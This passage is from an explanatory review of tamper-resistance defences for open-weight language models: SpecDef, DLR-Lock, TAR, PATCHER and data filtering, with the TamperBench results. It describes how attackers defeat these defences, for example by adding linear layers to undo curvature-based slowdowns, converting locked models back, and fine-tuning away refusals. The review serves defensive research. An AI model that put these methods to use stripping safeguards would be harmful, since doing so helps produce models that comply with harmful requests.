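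The stability limit from earlier sections probably explains much of this, because it makes gradient descent leave the sharp regions that the developer wants to reach. But the experiment used a tiny network, one optimizer and two rough measures of difficulty, and a developer can spend far more on the search than most attackers can spend on fine-tuning. The experiment suggests that the search is hard, but it doesn't show that it is impossible.

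### Two limits on slowing down training

Rosati and colleagues prove two more general results about defences that slow training by raising curvature, including their own method, SpecDef.

According to the first theorem, only changes to the weight matrices can raise the largest curvature without limit, provided the data are bounded and the derivatives of the activation functions are at most about 1. This is because each block of the Hessian is built from weight matrices, these derivatives, and data. Most current networks roughly meet these conditions. For example, SiLU's slope never exceeds about 1.1. For normalization layers, the proof also relies on the small constant that prevents division by zero.

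The second theorem limits the cost of undoing such a change. Suppose a network has n weight matrices and the largest singular value of any of them is M. By adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers, an attacker can get an equivalent network in which no singular value exceeds

M^(1/k).

If M is one million, k = 3 reduces the maximum to 100. The model's size grows linearly with k, but the k an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of M.

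This gives the attacker an advantage as the multiplier grows. When Rosati and colleagues deformed one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding one layer was enough to restore normal relearning at a multiplier of 100,000, two at one million, and three at one billion. The attacker therefore needed only two more layers to counter a multiplier 10,000 times larger.

Deforming every layer increased the computing resources needed to undo the slowdown. For the small model SmolLM2, undoing it took a model about 4 times as large as the deformed one at a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times at one million, and 10 times at ten million. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases are a nuisance, but many gaming graphics cards have that much memory.

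The theorem gives an amount of effort that is always enough for an attack, so an attack may need less. Rosati and colleagues argue that attacks needing much less are unlikely, but they acknowledge that SpecDef doesn't try to hide its added layers.

Both theorems are about curvature, so they don't rule out defences that make each training step take more computation or leave an attacker with more to learn.

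### Safety without security

A defence that an expert can reverse may still prevent accidents. This is the reason to use SpecDef in what Rosati and colleagues call the safety regime, where nobody is trying to defeat it. A company might weaken a model's refusals by mistake while fine-tuning it for customer service, or reinforcement learning might accidentally reward unsafe behaviour. Making the model harder to retrain can help in these cases, and it may also help a developer show that it acted responsibly. Rosati and colleagues say that in the security regime, where attackers try to defeat the defence, SpecDef would deter only those with little skill or money and would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons.

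Sakamoto and colleagues point out a further weakness in the case for friction against unskilled attackers. Once one capable person has unlocked a model and shared it, nobody else needs the skill or the budget. This is less of a problem for preventing accidents, because a company that isn't trying to remove a safeguard has less reason to look for an unlocked copy. But SpecDef obstructs all fine-tuning, so an honest company that wants to adapt the model would also prefer the unlocked copy, and would then lose the protection against accidents.

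A lock that blocked only harmful training would avoid this conflict. For security against determined attackers, Rosati and colleagues point to methods outside machine learning, such as hardware that verifies what is running on it and encryption that allows computation on encrypted data.

### Making each training step expensive

Sakamoto and colleagues' own method, DLR-Lock, changes the architecture and does not preserve exact equivalence. They assume that attackers know how the method works, a standard assumption in cryptography. A model counts as locked by a factor κ if reaching any given performance on any task takes at least κ times as many GPU-hours as it would starting from the original model.

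The method exploits a difference between running a network and training it. A network that is only running can discard each layer's output once later layers no longer need it. Training has to store those outputs, or compute them again, because the gradient depends on them. DLR-Lock therefore replaces each MLP with a long chain of thin layers that has about the same number of weights:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢUᵢσ(VᵢRMSNorm(hᵢ)).

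Here σ is SiLU and αᵢ is a learned number. The matrix Vᵢ compresses the d-dimensional vector to r numbers, and Uᵢ expands them back to d. Each layer has about 2dr weights, so a smaller r allows a longer chain. In Qwen3-0.6B, d is 1,024 and r is 32, so 141 thin layers replace each MLP.

If an attacker stores every output and the MLPs account for most of the memory, κ grows at least in proportion to d/r. But the attacker can save memory by recomputing outputs during the backward pass, which in the simplest version adds only a third more arithmetic. The memory requirement is therefore a much weaker barrier than the formula implies, although recomputing through a long chain is slow in practice.

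The chain only approximates the MLP it replaces. Sakamoto and colleagues first trained each chain separately for 500,000 steps to imitate its MLP, then trained all the chains together for 100,000 steps to match the original model's predictions. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after locking.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.3 → 36.8 | 33.7 → 29.0 | 47.3 → 43.5 |
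| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.4 → 48.5 | 43.0 → 38.9 | 60.4 → 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 → 58.1 | 56.7 → 49.7 | 74.9 → 70.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter model lost 15 points on MMLU, which is a large loss for any defence. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest this happened because they didn't have Qwen's original training data and gave the 8B model no more training text than the small ones. When they pretrained their own models and locked them on the same data, accuracy fell by at most 2.9 points on any test. But those models were close to guessing on MMLU even before locking, so a loss of knowledge wouldn't have shown up in their scores. Tripling the second stage of training brought the 0.6B model's WikiText perplexity back to its original 21.5. More training might also restore the 8B model's MMLU score, but nobody has shown this yet.

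The locked models also run more slowly. With purpose-built software, the locked Qwen3-8B took 1.22 times as long as the original to process prompts of 32,768 tokens, and 2.35 times as long for prompts of 1,024 tokens. Shortening each chain from 143 layers to 35 reduced these ratios to 1.04 and 1.24.

### How well DLR-Lock resists fine-tuning

In the main test, Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on WikiText-103, a collection of encyclopedia articles. The locked model never reached the original's best loss, and to reach its own best loss it needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the original needed to reach that same loss, or 6.4 times as many arithmetic operations including recomputation. For Qwen3-1.7B, these factors were 10.0 and 13.3. In wall-clock time, the factors were 109 for the smaller model and 189 for the larger one, but an attacker with better software could reduce them.

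Resistance was weaker in the models they pretrained themselves. In each cell of the next table, the first number is how many times more training the locked model needed, measured in tokens (steps for SST-2), and the second is how many times longer the training took.

| Fine-tuning data | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 2.5 / 62 | 3.1 / 48 | 2.4 / 40 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.8 / 48 | 1.7 / 29 | 1.6 / 28 |
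| BeaverTails (harmful replies) | 3.2 / 39 | 2.2 / 17 | 1.9 / 17 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1.0 / 29 | 1.0 / 21 | 0.9 / 15 |

The token figures compare how soon each model reached the locked model's best or final loss. For BeaverTails, the times compare how soon each model reached its own best loss. For SST-2, both figures compare how soon the models reached 90% accuracy.

The extra training needed for harmful replies shrank as the models grew, which is discouraging for a defence meant for large models. Sakamoto and colleagues also measured only how well the fine-tuned models predicted harmful text, not whether they complied with harmful requests.

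In a control experiment, Sakamoto and colleagues replaced each MLP with a single wide layer instead of a deep chain. Fine-tuning stalled at the same loss, so depth doesn't cause the gap in loss, though it does add time and memory. They attribute the gap to the mismatch between the new architecture and the original one. Imperfect copying could also contribute, since every version in this comparison went through the same distillation.

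Training only low-rank adapters on the attention weights didn't bypass the lock. Its best loss was 2.64, compared with 2.50 for fine-tuning the whole locked model and 2.34 for the unlocked one. Without recomputation, this attack also ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte H100.

Converting the locked model back into an ordinary one is a more serious threat. In the 0.6B test, reaching the lowest range of perplexity took about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, slightly more than the 6.3 × 10¹⁸ used to lock the model and about 50 times as many as one fine-tuning run. The recovered model was still improving, so full recovery would take more. Recovery would also be less efficient without the text used for locking. At the largest budget tested, perplexity was 15.2 with that text and 15.7 to 16.1 with other web text. Nobody would use this much compute for a single task, but one person could do the conversion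 and share the result with everyone else. Producing an unlocked copy to share therefore takes more compute with DLR-Lock than with SpecDef, but DLR-Lock substantially reduces the model's quality.

### Training against simulated attacks

Other defences keep the architecture and train the model to withstand tampering. TAR, a well-known example from 2025, simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguards survive them. These methods change the model's function, so developers have to check whether its other abilities have changed.

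Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, compared such defences under the same conditions. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, searching 40 combinations of settings for each. They scored compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1 using StrongREJECT, which also accounts for how specific and convincing the replies are. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, an attack could ruin a model and still appear successful. Qwen3-8B's accuracy, for example, fell from 59% to 18% when the search maximized harmfulness alone.

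Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The next table compares three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the defended weights that each method's inventors released. The CRL defence trains the model to separate its internal representations of harmful and harmless material.

| Version | MMLU-Pro before tampering | Worst harmfulness score after tampering |
|---|---|---|
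| Undefended | 45% | 0.88 |
| CRL | 45% | 0.87 |
| TAR | 18% | 0.76 |

CRL kept the model's abilities but barely changed the worst-case score. TAR lowered that score by 0.12, but the model lost 27 points of accuracy, more than half of what it had. About 8 of those points were lost to answers in the wrong format, and the rest to wrong answers. TAR's modest gain in safety is also hard to interpret, because a less capable model gives less specific and convincing replies when it does comply.

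Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models with about 8 billion parameters. On the Llama models, CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, no better than guessing among ten answers. The average harmfulness score after malicious tampering still reached at least 0.70. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD changed this average by at most 0.04 compared with no defence.

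The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster for this attack, it cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The weaker attack is roughly what a careless company might do with a contaminated dataset, so some adversarial training may be useful in the safety regime. Against the full-strength version of the attack, no setting of Booster or TAR brought the score below 0.82.

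Later work suggests that the simulated attacks may have been too short. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the model to minimize

½L(θ + δ) + ½L(θ),

where L measures how badly the model predicts safe replies. The model therefore learns to refuse both with its own weights θ and with the attack's change added to them. PATCHER reuses each δ for 1,000 training steps, which makes long simulated attacks affordable. With simulations of only 50 steps, it gave little protection.

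The main test fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The harmful examples in each row below come from a different dataset, and the figures are attack success rates on AdvBench in percent.

| Source of harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 | 91.2 | 18.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 92.1 | 37.1 |
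| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 97.0 | 71.4 |

The simulated attacks in PATCHER's training used BeaverTails, so the first row is its easiest test. Against Toxic-DPO, its advantage over ordinary safety training almost disappeared. An attacker can choose the data, so the last row is the most relevant to security.

PATCHER's drawbacks look moderate. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training and used 26% more memory. A parallel version took 1.55 times as long but needed more GPUs. Accuracy on mathematics after fine-tuning was about the same as with ordinary safety training. This shows that the model could still learn a new task, but it is a narrower test than the broad knowledge test on which TAR did badly.

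### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then can't recover the knowledge by changing coordinates and has to supply it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) lists filtering among the current defences that act on the model itself. Separate programs that screen prompts and replies, by contrast, can't stop anyone from changing the weights.

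TamperBench tested only defences based on refusals, but Rosati and colleagues included a filtered model from Deep Ignorance, a 2025 project by O'Brien and colleagues, in their relearning test. The table shows how many steps of training on hazardous biology questions each model needed to pass 60% accuracy. GradDiff is an unlearning method.

| Model | Accuracy at the start | Steps at rate 10⁻⁵ | Steps at rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
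|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unprotected | 48.2% | 20 | 10 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8% | Not reached in 510 | 126 |

The filtered model resisted training longest at both rates, even though it started closer to the target than the models with unlearning or TAR. At the lower rate, it had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. At the higher rate, it resisted for 126 steps, which is still very little training. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the filtered model has a different base from the others, and even the unfiltered version of that base learns poorly at low rates. Comparing the filtered model with its own unfiltered version would show how much of the resistance comes from filtering.

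Rosati and colleagues didn't measure how filtering affected the model's other abilities, but some drawbacks follow from the method itself. Developers have to filter the data before pretraining, so they can't apply the method to an existing model and would have to train a new one. Filtering also withholds the knowledge from legitimate users, such as biologists working on vaccines. And it suits dangers that depend on specialized knowledge much better than those, such as harassment, that require only ordinary language skills.
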